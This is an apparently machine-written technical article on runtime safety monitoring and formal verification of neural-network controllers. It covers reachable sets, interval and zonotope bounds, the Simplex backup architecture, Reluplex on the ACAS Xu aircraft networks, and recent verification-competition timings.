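# Runtime safety monitoring of neural-network control systems, and why offline verification is too slow to run on board

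## The control loop, the deadline and the reachable set

In a neural-network control system, a neural network computes the commands that move a machine such as a car, robot or aircraft. A runtime safety monitor is a program that runs alongside the network, checks whether the machine is safe while it operates, and warns or intervenes when safety is in doubt. Offline verification is an attempt to prove mathematically, before the machine goes into service, that no permitted starting condition leads to an accident. It runs on a workstation or server. Xiang (2021) argued in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* that offline methods need too much computation to be run repeatedly on board from the machine's current state. Whether they do depends on the system, the computer and the time between two commands.

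Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Sensors measure the plant, the network turns the measurements into a command, the plant responds, and the sensors measure again. The time between commands is the control period. A typical case appears in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the record of a friendly competition between verification tools. A car on cruise control follows another at about 30 metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. It returns an acceleration command, which stays fixed until the next one. The car's actual acceleration a lags behind the command c, changing at the rate −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where v is the car's speed.

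The car travels three metres in 0.1 seconds. To check every command, the system has to read the sensors, run the network and check safety within that time. If the check alone takes 0.3 seconds, the car has moved nine metres by the time the result is ready.

An open-loop analysis studies the network alone. It can establish, for example, that the network commands braking whenever the gap is below a given distance, but not that the braking comes early enough, because that depends on how the car responds and what the network commands next. A closed-loop analysis follows the network and the plant, here the car, together over time.

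### The reachable set

A closed-loop analysis begins with an initial set, which contains every state the system may start in. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road, at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 metres along, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The car ahead then starts to brake. The analysis checks whether, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. These five seconds, called the horizon, contain 50 control periods. At the start, the gap is at least 79 metres and the required distance is at most 52.3 metres.

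A simulation follows one starting state, and between any two that an engineer has tried lie infinitely many others. The reachable set covers them all. Call the initial set R₀, and let F(x) be the state one control period after state x, with the network choosing the command. Then

R₁ = {F(x) : x in R₀}, R₂ = {F(x) : x in R₁},

and so on up to the horizon. The system is safe over the horizon if none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, here the states in which the gap is too short. A careful tool also bounds the motion between the sampling moments, since a car can hit something halfway through a period.

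Tools can rarely compute these sets exactly. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) notes this difficulty even for plants without a network, and adding a network creates further difficulty. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum can have either sign within the set being analyzed, the neuron is undecided, and an exact analysis has to keep both cases. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the description of the exact set grows in proportion to the number of undecided neurons, which depends on the sizes of the initial set and the network and on the number of time steps.

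Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set, such as a box, that is certain to contain the reachable set but may be larger. If the box does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set, and the proof is complete. If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the box may be too big. A method is sound if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, provided its model is right. A sound method can still be useless. For example, a method that always returns a box around all conceivable states is sound, but it can't prove that any system avoids the unsafe states.

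In a closed loop, the excess in the bounds at one step feeds into the next. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual method, which bounds the network's command over the current set, moves the plant for one period under every command within those bounds, and repeats from the larger set that results. For example, suppose a plant's only state is a position error x, the controller commands a correction u = −0.5x, and the next error is x + u. If x starts between −1 and 1, the true error halves at every step. An analysis that treats x and u as separate intervals adds −0.5 to 0.5 onto −1 to 1 and gets −1.5 to 1.5, because it ignores that the correction always opposes the error. After ten steps the true error is below 0.001, while the computed interval runs from about −58 to 58. Similarly, a crude analysis of the cruise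 control combines the shortest gap with the strongest acceleration, although the network may well brake at short gaps.

The shape of the enclosing set causes a second loss, known as the wrapping effect. Rotating a square by 45 degrees and enclosing it in an upright square makes the sides about 1.41 times as long. After eight such steps, each starting from the last enclosing square, the original square is back where it began, but the enclosing square has sides 16 times as long.

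There are two common remedies, and both take extra computing time. One is to analyse several steps together, which preserves the dependence between state and command. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability, as opposed to concrete reachability, which computes a new set at each step. The optimisation problem in the symbolic method grows with every step included. The other remedy is to split the initial set into smaller pieces and analyse each one. *Over- and Under-Approximating Reachable Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018) recommends this to reduce wrapping. The cruise-control benchmark starts with four uncertain quantities, so halving each range once gives 16 boxes, and halving again gives 256.

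### Bounds through two neurons, by hand

The step that bounds the network is simple enough to do by hand. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) use a toy network that steers an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two ReLU neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is the first minus the second, a steering angle that must not exceed 20.

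Bounding a weighted sum requires separating positive from negative weights, because a negative weight turns the largest input into the smallest product. With W⁺ for the positive weights of a layer, W⁻ for the negative ones and b for the constants the layer adds, the rule is

lower bound = W⁺ · (lower inputs) + W⁻ · (upper inputs) + b,

upper bound = W⁺ · (upper inputs) + W⁻ · (lower inputs) + b.

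All weights into the two neurons are positive, so the first sum lies between 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 and 2·6 + 3·5 = 27, and the second between 4 + 1 = 5 and 6 + 5 = 11. Neither can be negative, so both ReLUs leave their sums unchanged. The output weights are 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, which gives a lower bound of 11 − 11 = 0 and an upper bound of 27 − 5 = 22. The check fails because 22 is above 20.

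The true range is much narrower, from 6 to 16, because with both neurons active the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. An output of 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic cannot rule this out because it does not account for both neurons having the same inputs, a flaw known as the dependency problem.

Wang and colleagues fix it in two ways. The first carries the formula x + 2y through the network instead of bare numbers, which gives the exact range, 6 to 16. The second splits the range of y at 3. The lower half gives 2 to 16 and the upper half 6 to 20, so the output lies between 2 and 20 and the check succeeds, but with twice the work.

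Formulas help less when a neuron's input can be either negative or positive. If we subtract 15 from the first sum, it ranges from −4 to 12. The ReLU changes this range to 0 to 12, and no single linear formula describes the result for all inputs. As *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, plain intervals drop the relation between such a neuron's input and output, and in deep networks the bounds often become too wide to be meaningful. Solving an optimisation problem for each neuron can tighten the bounds, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) contrasts this option with interval arithmetic.

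The main advantage of plain intervals on board is that they need little computation. Each bound uses every weight once, so computing both takes about twice as many multiplications as running the network, and the amount of work is the same every time.

### What a proof made before deployment leaves open

Even when a proof on a server succeeds, there is still reason to run a monitor on board, because the proof covers only the model, the initial set and the network that went into it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that open environments, uncertain perception and incomplete models always leave a gap between the evidence gathered beforehand and what happens in operation.

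The cruise-control benchmark illustrates the gap. Its scenario contains two cars, and the one in front brakes in a prescribed way. The proof does not cover a van that cuts in between them, or a car with worn brakes whose response no longer matches the equation above. The benchmark also gives the network the true state of the plant, whereas Xiang stresses that real measurements contain noise and that a slight change in a network's input can produce a completely different output. Finally, when developers retrain a network, a proof about the old weights does not carry over to the new ones. Zheng and colleagues list renewing the evidence after an update among the open research problems.

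Engineers can widen the proof to cover some of this by allowing for a larger initial set, a range of brake strengths or a band of sensor error. Each addition enlarges the reachable sets and loosens the bounds, and no range of parameters covers an obstacle missing from the model. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) considered it unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify all parts of an autonomous system, and saw monitors and safety architectures as among the most promising alternatives.

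Analysis on board is easier in one respect, because the reachable set has less room to grow. The analysis can start from the latest measurement, which gives the gap far more precisely than the benchmark's 21-metre spread, and it may need to look only a second or two ahead. It can also account for the van if the sensors detect it. But the worn brakes remain a problem, because the onboard analysis also uses a model of the plant, and running the analysis more often does not correct the model.

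### What an onboard computer can promise

Some onboard computers are now about as powerful as servers were not long ago. One example is the Jetson Thor, a module for robots that became generally available in August 2025 (Maheshwari, 2025, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*). NVIDIA lists up to 14 processor cores, 2,560 graphics cores and 128 gigabytes of memory for it, at a configurable power of 40 to 130 watts. Its advertised speed of 2,070 trillion operations per second is for 4-bit numbers, which are better suited to running neural networks than to computing bounds that must hold with certainty.

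A safety check can use only part of such a machine. On the Jetson Thor, all processor cores share a 16-megabyte cache, and the check shares the module's memory link of 273 gigabytes per second with cameras, perception networks and planning software. Other machines offer far less. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran their safety functions on one core of an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip, with 256 megabytes of memory.

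Sharing also makes timing unpredictable, so average speed doesn't show whether every output will meet its deadline. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran one image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a smaller relative of the Thor, against a budget of 100 milliseconds, the same as the cruise controller's period. The network took 14.5 milliseconds on the idle processor. When other programs loaded the processor to 25 per cent, the average rose to only 33.4 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile reached 111.4. Under a heavier mixed load, the average reached 104 milliseconds and the 99th percentile 165. The outputs stayed correct throughout, but some came late. The same classifier stayed below 11 milliseconds on the graphics processor, but it ran there with different software and lower numerical precision, so the comparison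 does not isolate the effect of the hardware.

Timing on graphics processors also varies, because an ordinary processor usually has to start their work and collect the results. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, trace part of the variation to interrupts and scheduling in Linux. By keeping the whole loop on the graphics processor, they cut the jitter of a camera-to-display pipeline from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds. A car with a 100-millisecond period could tolerate the larger figure, but it is longer than the entire period of a machine that runs its loop every 4 milliseconds.

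A designer needs to know the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on given hardware, and measurement alone does not establish it. Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum with a small neural network and a control period of 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 samples, the round trip through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. Every sample met the deadline, the slowest by 24 microseconds, but the data do not rule out a slower one. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, cautions in its advisory circular *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) that a program's worst-case time may rise significantly when other cores are busy. It asks applicants to show that critical software has enough time with everything running, and it considers tests on the final hardware more reliable than simulation.

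Verification tools are poorly suited to the control loop's deadline. A tool that splits whenever its bounds are too loose takes longest when the reachable set passes close to the unsafe set, which is when the answer matters most. To get a worst-case time, a designer has to cap the number of splits and accept an inconclusive result when the tool reaches the cap.

### Monitors and the Simplex architecture

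An open result is tolerable if the system has a sensible way to respond, which the Simplex architecture provides. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a monitor with a rule for switching between them. The backup doesn't have to perform well, and might only brake a car or keep a drone hovering. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) traces the design to a weakness of plain duplication, where two copies of a learned component can share the same fault.

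The monitor must switch to the backup before the car is in danger, because the backup needs room to act. It can hold off only while the backup could still keep the system safe if it took over now. If the monitor decides once per period, the backup must also be able to do so one period later.

Nesti and colleagues computed such a condition for their pendulum in advance. They estimated the region of states from which the backup controller brings the pendulum back upright, and enclosed part of it in an ellipsoid, the set of states x with xᵀPx < 1 for a fixed matrix P. On board, the monitor evaluates xᵀPx, which took less than 0.4 microseconds. The backup takes over when the value reaches 1, and the network regains control only once the value has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. The monitor also treats a late command from the network as a fault. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge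 that the guarantee is incomplete because the monitor doesn't test the predicted next state, and a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region within one period. They left the prediction out for lack of time and resources, and never saw the pendulum leave the region this way in their experiments.

Zheng and colleagues describe a gentler design called shielding, in which the monitor rejects or alters a single command and leaves the network in control. Other designs recompute the switching condition during operation, and Xiang and colleagues already mention in their survey reachability calculations that take tens of milliseconds for this purpose. In all these designs, a loose over-approximation leads to false alarms, in which the backup takes over although the system was safe. A car that brakes for no reason on a motorway is a hazard, so loose bounds can reduce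 safety as well as comfort.

Three questions apply to any such system, whether it is a proof run on a server or a monitor run on a single core. What is its worst-case computation time, on which hardware, and how does that compare with the time available? Does a positive result guarantee safety over a horizon, bound the present state, or only give a warning that is usually right? What assumptions about the plant, sensors, surroundings and backup controller does the result depend on?

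## Aircraft collision avoidance: network checks that took hours

Xiang cites ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, to show how slow offline verification can be. All large commercial aircraft must carry an older system, TCAS, designed in response to midair collisions. ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS, and its unmanned variant, ACAS Xu, advises horizontal turns.

The developers of ACAS Xu computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to replace it. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and together they need less than 3 megabytes.

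The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers fixed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

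Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests can check much of a table with a finite number of entries, but a network also responds to all the inputs between those entries. Katz and colleagues therefore wanted to prove properties for whole ranges of inputs. These properties are all open-loop, meaning that they describe the network's output for a given input and not how the aircraft then moves.

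### How Reluplex searches for a violation

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds. Most of the conditions on such an input are linear. Its values must lie within given ranges, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and a violation means, for example, that one score is lower than another.

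The simplex algorithm, which is unrelated to the Simplex architecture for backup controllers, is a standard method for solving problems with only linear conditions. It gives every variable a trial value, which may lie outside that variable's permitted range. It then corrects the out-of-range values one at a time, adjusting other variables so that the equations still hold. If a variable is out of range and no other variable can change within its own range to bring it back, the problem has no solution.

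ReLU neurons do not fit this scheme because their output is not a linear function of their input. Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", represents each neuron by two variables, b for the weighted sum that enters it and f for its output. A correct solution must satisfy f = max(0, b) for every pair, but Reluplex allows violations during the search and repairs them later, as the simplex algorithm does with out-of-range values.

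A small example from Katz and colleagues shows the procedure. A network has one input, x, and two neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its output is their sum. The procedure checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

Reluplex starts with all values at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. Since the output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, Reluplex also sets f for the first neuron to 0.5. That neuron's b is still 0, which doesn't match its new f, so Reluplex raises b to 0.5. This requires x = 0.5, which makes b for the second neuron −0.5. The second neuron's f is 0, which is correct for a negative b. All conditions now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

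Sometimes one repair undoes another, and the search loops. When Reluplex has repaired the same pair five times, it splits the problem into two cases. One assumes that b is at least 0, so f = b, and the other that b is at most 0, so f = 0. Either assumption makes the neuron linear. To prove a property, Reluplex must rule out a violation in both cases.

Reluplex also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, handling positive and negative weights as interval arithmetic does. If the range of b no longer includes 0, the neuron is decided and needs no split. If a lower bound rises above an upper bound, the current case is impossible, and Reluplex can abandon it, sometimes along with several earlier splits. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons narrowed the ranges enough to decide all the others.

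### Doubling cases and NP-completeness

Each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so n neurons give 2ⁿ. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two solvers answered none. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, it was quick when it did not have to split the problem into cases and timed out whenever it did. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

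Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means, first, that a proposed violation is easy to check, by running the network on it. Second, the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof translates a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. In 3-SAT, one has to choose "true" or "false" for a number of variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause names three variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron is enough to evaluate a clause:

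y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If at least one of a clause's three q values is 1, y is 1; otherwise, y is 0. The network adds up the y values for all n clauses, and the verifier has to determine whether any input makes the sum equal n. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. An algorithm that could verify every ReLU network quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

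Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. But this result concerns how solving time grows for the hardest networks, so it sets no minimum time for a particular network of 300 neurons. It also doesn't describe typical networks, which are trained rather than designed to encode a puzzle. On the 41 networks for which it proved the first property, Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

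Proof time depends strongly on the width of the input ranges. In another experiment, Katz and colleagues let each of the five quantities in a fixed input vary by up to δ in either direction and checked whether the advice could change. For one such input, the proof took 14,560 seconds with δ = 0.1, 1,331 seconds with δ = 0.05 and 6 seconds with δ = 0.01. Making the ranges ten times narrower made the proof about 2,400 times faster. This is encouraging for onboard analysis, which starts from small sets. However, because the verification problem is NP-complete, a complete search is unlikely to have a practical worst-case time limit for networks in general.

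### The 100-hour figure

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of 394,517 seconds (about 110 hours), an average of 2.7 hours per network. It timed out on the other four.

The sixth property requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Proving this for just one network took 180,288 seconds, about 50 hours. The seventh property forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. Its input ranges cover almost every distance, angle and speed, and Reluplex timed out. Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input that violated the eighth property, on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already pointed to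 this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Xiang writes that verifying some ACAS Xu properties took more than 100 hours. The only figure above 100 hours in the 2017 results is the total for the first property, summed over 41 networks. The checks are independent, so 41 computers could have run them in parallel. The longest single proof that Reluplex completed took 50 hours.

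Even with the correction, Reluplex is too slow for a control loop. An average of 2.7 hours is almost 100,000 of the cruise controller's 0.1-second periods. The claim that such checks were too slow to repeat on board was therefore true in 2017, even without the 100-hour figure.

### From hours to seconds

The same networks have since become a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run verification tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an ACAS Xu benchmark with 186 problems and a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The benchmark applies the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. Three tools, nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN,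 solved all 186 problems, and PyRAT solved all but one.

The table compares Reluplex with nnenum, which was the fastest of the three on most of these problems. Where a property concerns several networks, the 2017 figure is an average over those with the stated result.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Time per network, 2017 | Time per network, nnenum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours | usually 1.3 to 3.3 seconds |
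| 2 | violated by 35 networks, holds for 1 | 39 minutes (violations) | 1.1 to 5.8 seconds |
| 3 | holds for 42 networks | 11 minutes | 0.9 to 1.5 seconds |
| 4 | holds for 42 networks | 5 minutes | 0.9 to 1.4 seconds |
| 5 | holds | 5.4 hours | 1.9 seconds |
| 6 | holds | 50 hours | 4.7 seconds |
| 7 | timeout | no result | 32.7 seconds (violated) |
| 8 | violated | 11 hours | 1.2 seconds |
| 9 | holds | 28 hours | 2.9 seconds |
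| 10 | holds | 5.5 hours | 1.5 seconds |

The competition numbers its problems without naming the property each one tests, so the last column is based on the assumption that the problems follow the order of the ten properties. The answers support this assumption; for properties 3 and 4, for example, the only violations occur at the positions of the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out of those checks.

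For the sixth property, the time fell from 50 hours to 4.7 seconds, a factor of about 38,000. Some of this speedup is due to hardware, since nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors with 256 gigabytes of memory. nnenum needed more than a minute for the first property on at least two of the 45 networks, while α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds per network. The seventh property, on which Reluplex had timed out, turned out to be false. α,β-CROWN took 6.4 seconds to find a case where the network advises a strong turn even though the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds.

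Much of the remaining time is start-up, which a program already running on board would avoid. Kaulen and colleagues measured start-up times of about 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 6 seconds for α,β-CROWN on trivial networks, and the times for individual problems appear to include them. Without start-up, nnenum needed only about 0.2 seconds for many problems with narrow input ranges, such as those with an intruder directly ahead. That is still twice the cruise controller's period, on a much larger computer than most vehicles carry, and it covers only one pass through the network, without any motion of the plant.

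### Branch and bound

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on an approach called branch and bound. These tools use linear formulas to compute bounds for the network on a graphics processor. They discard a case once its bounds prove the property, and split it into smaller cases if the bounds are too loose. Unlike Reluplex, which searches for a single consistent set of values, branch and bound spends most of its effort on bounds that take little computation, and it can process many cases in parallel.

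The bounds improve on plain intervals by enclosing each undecided neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The toy steering network of Wang and colleagues illustrates this. With 15 subtracted from the first sum, its output is ReLU(2x + 3y − 15) − (x + y), for x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. The neuron's input lies between −4 and 12, so its output is at most 0.75z + 3. Substituting z = 2x + 3y − 15 gives an upper bound of 0.5x + 1.25y − 8.25 for the whole network, which is at most 1. Plain intervals give 7.

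The lower bound depends on α. With α = 0 it is −11, with α = 1 it is −9, and with α = 0.5 it is −7, which is the true minimum. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to such slopes, which the tool adjusts automatically in small steps that improve the bound. In this small example, the two lines already give the exact range, −7 to 1. In a network with hundreds of undecided neurons, the errors add up, and the tool has to split the problem, either by dividing an input range or by assuming, as Reluplex does, that a neuron's input is positive in one case and negative in the other. The β refers to a technique that uses the assumptions made in earlier splits to compute the bounds.

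These methods now handle much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu, which have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2025 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each of its 18 problems was to determine whether small changes to the input, affecting anywhere from one to all of its 150,528 values, could alter the classification. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 within a total limit of six hours.

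Size alone does not reliably predict difficulty, however. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved only 64.5 per cent of the problems. The tool's own developers had proposed this benchmark and left out images that a simpler method could verify. Another benchmark, based partly on ACAS Xu, uses a program called ReluSplitter to increase the number of undecided neurons in a network without changing the function it computes. Although nnenum had solved every original ACAS Xu problem, it solved 11 per cent of this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent. The difficulty therefore depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself.

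The competition also included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, a construction inspired by the proof of NP-completeness. Three tools solved all of them. NP-complete problems of moderate size can thus be manageable, although random 3-SAT problems are not necessarily the hardest.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the following year's competition, whose results the organisers presented in July 2026. The competition kept the 186 ACAS Xu problems and the limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of twelve other tools. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second. Two further sets of 50 ACAS Xu problems use a new format that can express relations between several networks or several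 runs of the same network.

Engineers can also run the ACAS Xu checks in ordinary engineering software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a MATLAB tutorial, available since the first release of 2026.

Other networks remain difficult to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe tests on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN made 60,000 checks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them, about 5 per cent, ended without an answer. For one classifier the share was 14 per cent. Even when checks take a few seconds on average, some can therefore take a thousand times longer or never finish.

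### What a single proof covers

Even 50 hours is acceptable for a proof that needs to be done only once. The ACAS Xu networks do not change during a flight, and the properties cover every input in the stated ranges. A proof that a network advises a strong right turn for all inputs in a range therefore still holds in flight, and no onboard computer has to repeat it. The ACAS Xu times are thus weak evidence that faster onboard methods are needed. They are needed when the answer depends on the current situation, for example whether this aircraft, from its present position, will stay clear of that intruder for the next ten seconds. Xiang's own monitor, an observer that bounds the current state of the plant, is meant for this kind of question.

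Speed still matters during development because every retrained network needs new proofs. Reluplex could take days or weeks of computing to produce them. With 2025 tools, the limit of 116 seconds per problem keeps the total for all 186 problems under six hours.

A proof about the network alone leaves most questions about the flight unanswered, partly because the ten properties cover only selected situations. The first property applies only when the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and flying at no more than 18 metres per second, while the aircraft itself is flying at 349 metres per second or more. It doesn't restrict the advice for an intruder at half that distance.

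Correct advice may also come too late to prevent a collision. The fifth property requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It covers distances of 76 to 122 metres and speeds of up to 122 metres per second for each aircraft, with the two flying in nearly opposite directions. At the highest speeds, they pass each other within about half a second, during which a strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by 1.5 degrees. The property still holds for the network because it concerns which advice has the lowest score, not what happens afterwards. Katz and colleagues leave proving that following the advice avoids collisions to future work.

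Such a proof has to follow a sequence of decisions. Each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course and, together with the time until vertical separation is lost, determines which of the 45 networks computes the next piece of advice. The intruder may also turn. Sensor errors complicate the proof further, and the experiments with δ cover them only around five selected inputs of one network.

Rounding errors can also invalidate the proof. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers and monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues do not claim that its results are guaranteed to be sound. Rounding affects later tools too. Kaulen and colleagues found violations that occurred on one computer but not on another because the two rounded differently. For the same reason, a network's outputs on an aircraft's processor may differ slightly from those in the proof.

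Verification tools can also contain errors. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consists of 50 problems with deliberately hidden violations. NeuralSAT wrongly classified 12 of them as safe, and CORA, another tool, wrongly classified 18. Neither gave a wrong answer on ACAS Xu, but a proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. The organisers hope to require proofs that a separate program can check.

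A closed-loop analysis covers some of the flight behavior that a check of the network alone misses, but it has to bound the network's outputs again at every step. VerticalCAS, a related benchmark for climbing and descending, has been analyzed this way.

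## Twelve control benchmarks in 2026: computing time against control time

VerticalCAS and the cruise control described earlier are two of the twelve benchmarks in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition. For each benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues specify a plant, one or more networks, a control period, an initial set and a requirement, such as that a drone climb to about one metre and stay there. Four tools took part. CORA comes from the Technical University of Munich, and JuliaReach from researchers in Denmark, Uruguay and Mexico. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops. immrax, from Georgia Tech, began as a tool for interval arithmetic.

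All four ran on the same server, which has a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. Its specification lists no graphics processor.

### One control period, step by step

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach repeat the same cycle every control period. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes it for CORA. In the cruise control, the cycle starts with a set that contains all possible positions, speeds and accelerations of the two cars at the moment of measurement. The tool passes this set through the network to get a set of commands guaranteed to contain every acceleration the network could output.

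The tool then attaches the command to the state as an extra variable. The car holds each command until the next one arrives, so this variable stays constant during the period, and the equations to solve are

dx/dt = f(x, u), du/dt = 0,

where x is the state, u the command and f the plant's equations of motion. The six state variables of the cruise control thus become seven. From these equations the tool computes one set for the end of the period and another that covers every moment in between, which it compares with the unsafe states. It then drops the command variable, and the set for the end of the period becomes the start of the next cycle. The cruise control needs 50 cycles. A benchmark in which a cart balances a pole needs 500, because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds.

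The tool must keep track of which command belongs to which state. Otherwise the bounds keep growing, as they did in the earlier example, where x and the correction u = −0.5x had separate intervals. The way the tool represents its sets mainly determines how much of this link it preserves and how long a cycle takes.

### Zonotopes, Taylor models, star sets and linear bounds

A zonotope is the shape that results from stretching, shearing or projecting a box. It contains all points

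x = c + ζ₁g₁ + ζ₂g₂ + … + ζₚgₚ, with every ζ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g are the generators. In the example, the error is x = ζ and the command is u = −0.5ζ. Both contain the same ζ, so their sum is exactly 0.5ζ, and after ten steps the computed error is as small as the true one. Rotating a zonotope only rotates its generators, so the square that grew sixteenfold in the earlier example would keep its size.

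Zonotopes lose precision at undecided ReLU neurons. A zonotope can represent only linear functions exactly, so the tool replaces the neuron with a line and an error band. In the toy steering network, one neuron's input z lay between −4 and 12. Its band is 0.75z + 1.5 ± 1.5, which includes outputs as low as −3, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. Each band also adds a generator, so a layer of 64 undecided neurons adds 64. When there are too many generators, the tool merges some and loses some of the links between variables.

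CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the ζs may also appear as squares, products and higher powers. These sets can be curved, so the tool can replace a neuron with a parabola. For the neuron above, Kochdumper and colleagues' formula gives 0.047(z + 4)², and the width of the error band shrinks from 3 to about 2.1. If z lies between −1 and 1, the width falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But the description of the set grows quickly. Squaring a sum of ten generators produces 55 terms, so the tool has to keep shortening the result.

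The plant poses a similar problem, because equations of motion often contain products and sines that bend a set. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach handle this with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a remainder, an interval that covers the polynomial's error, as in 3x − 0.5x² ± 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. The amount of computation grows with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 3 has up to 35 terms in 4 variables and up to 455 in 12, and each state variable needs its own polynomial.

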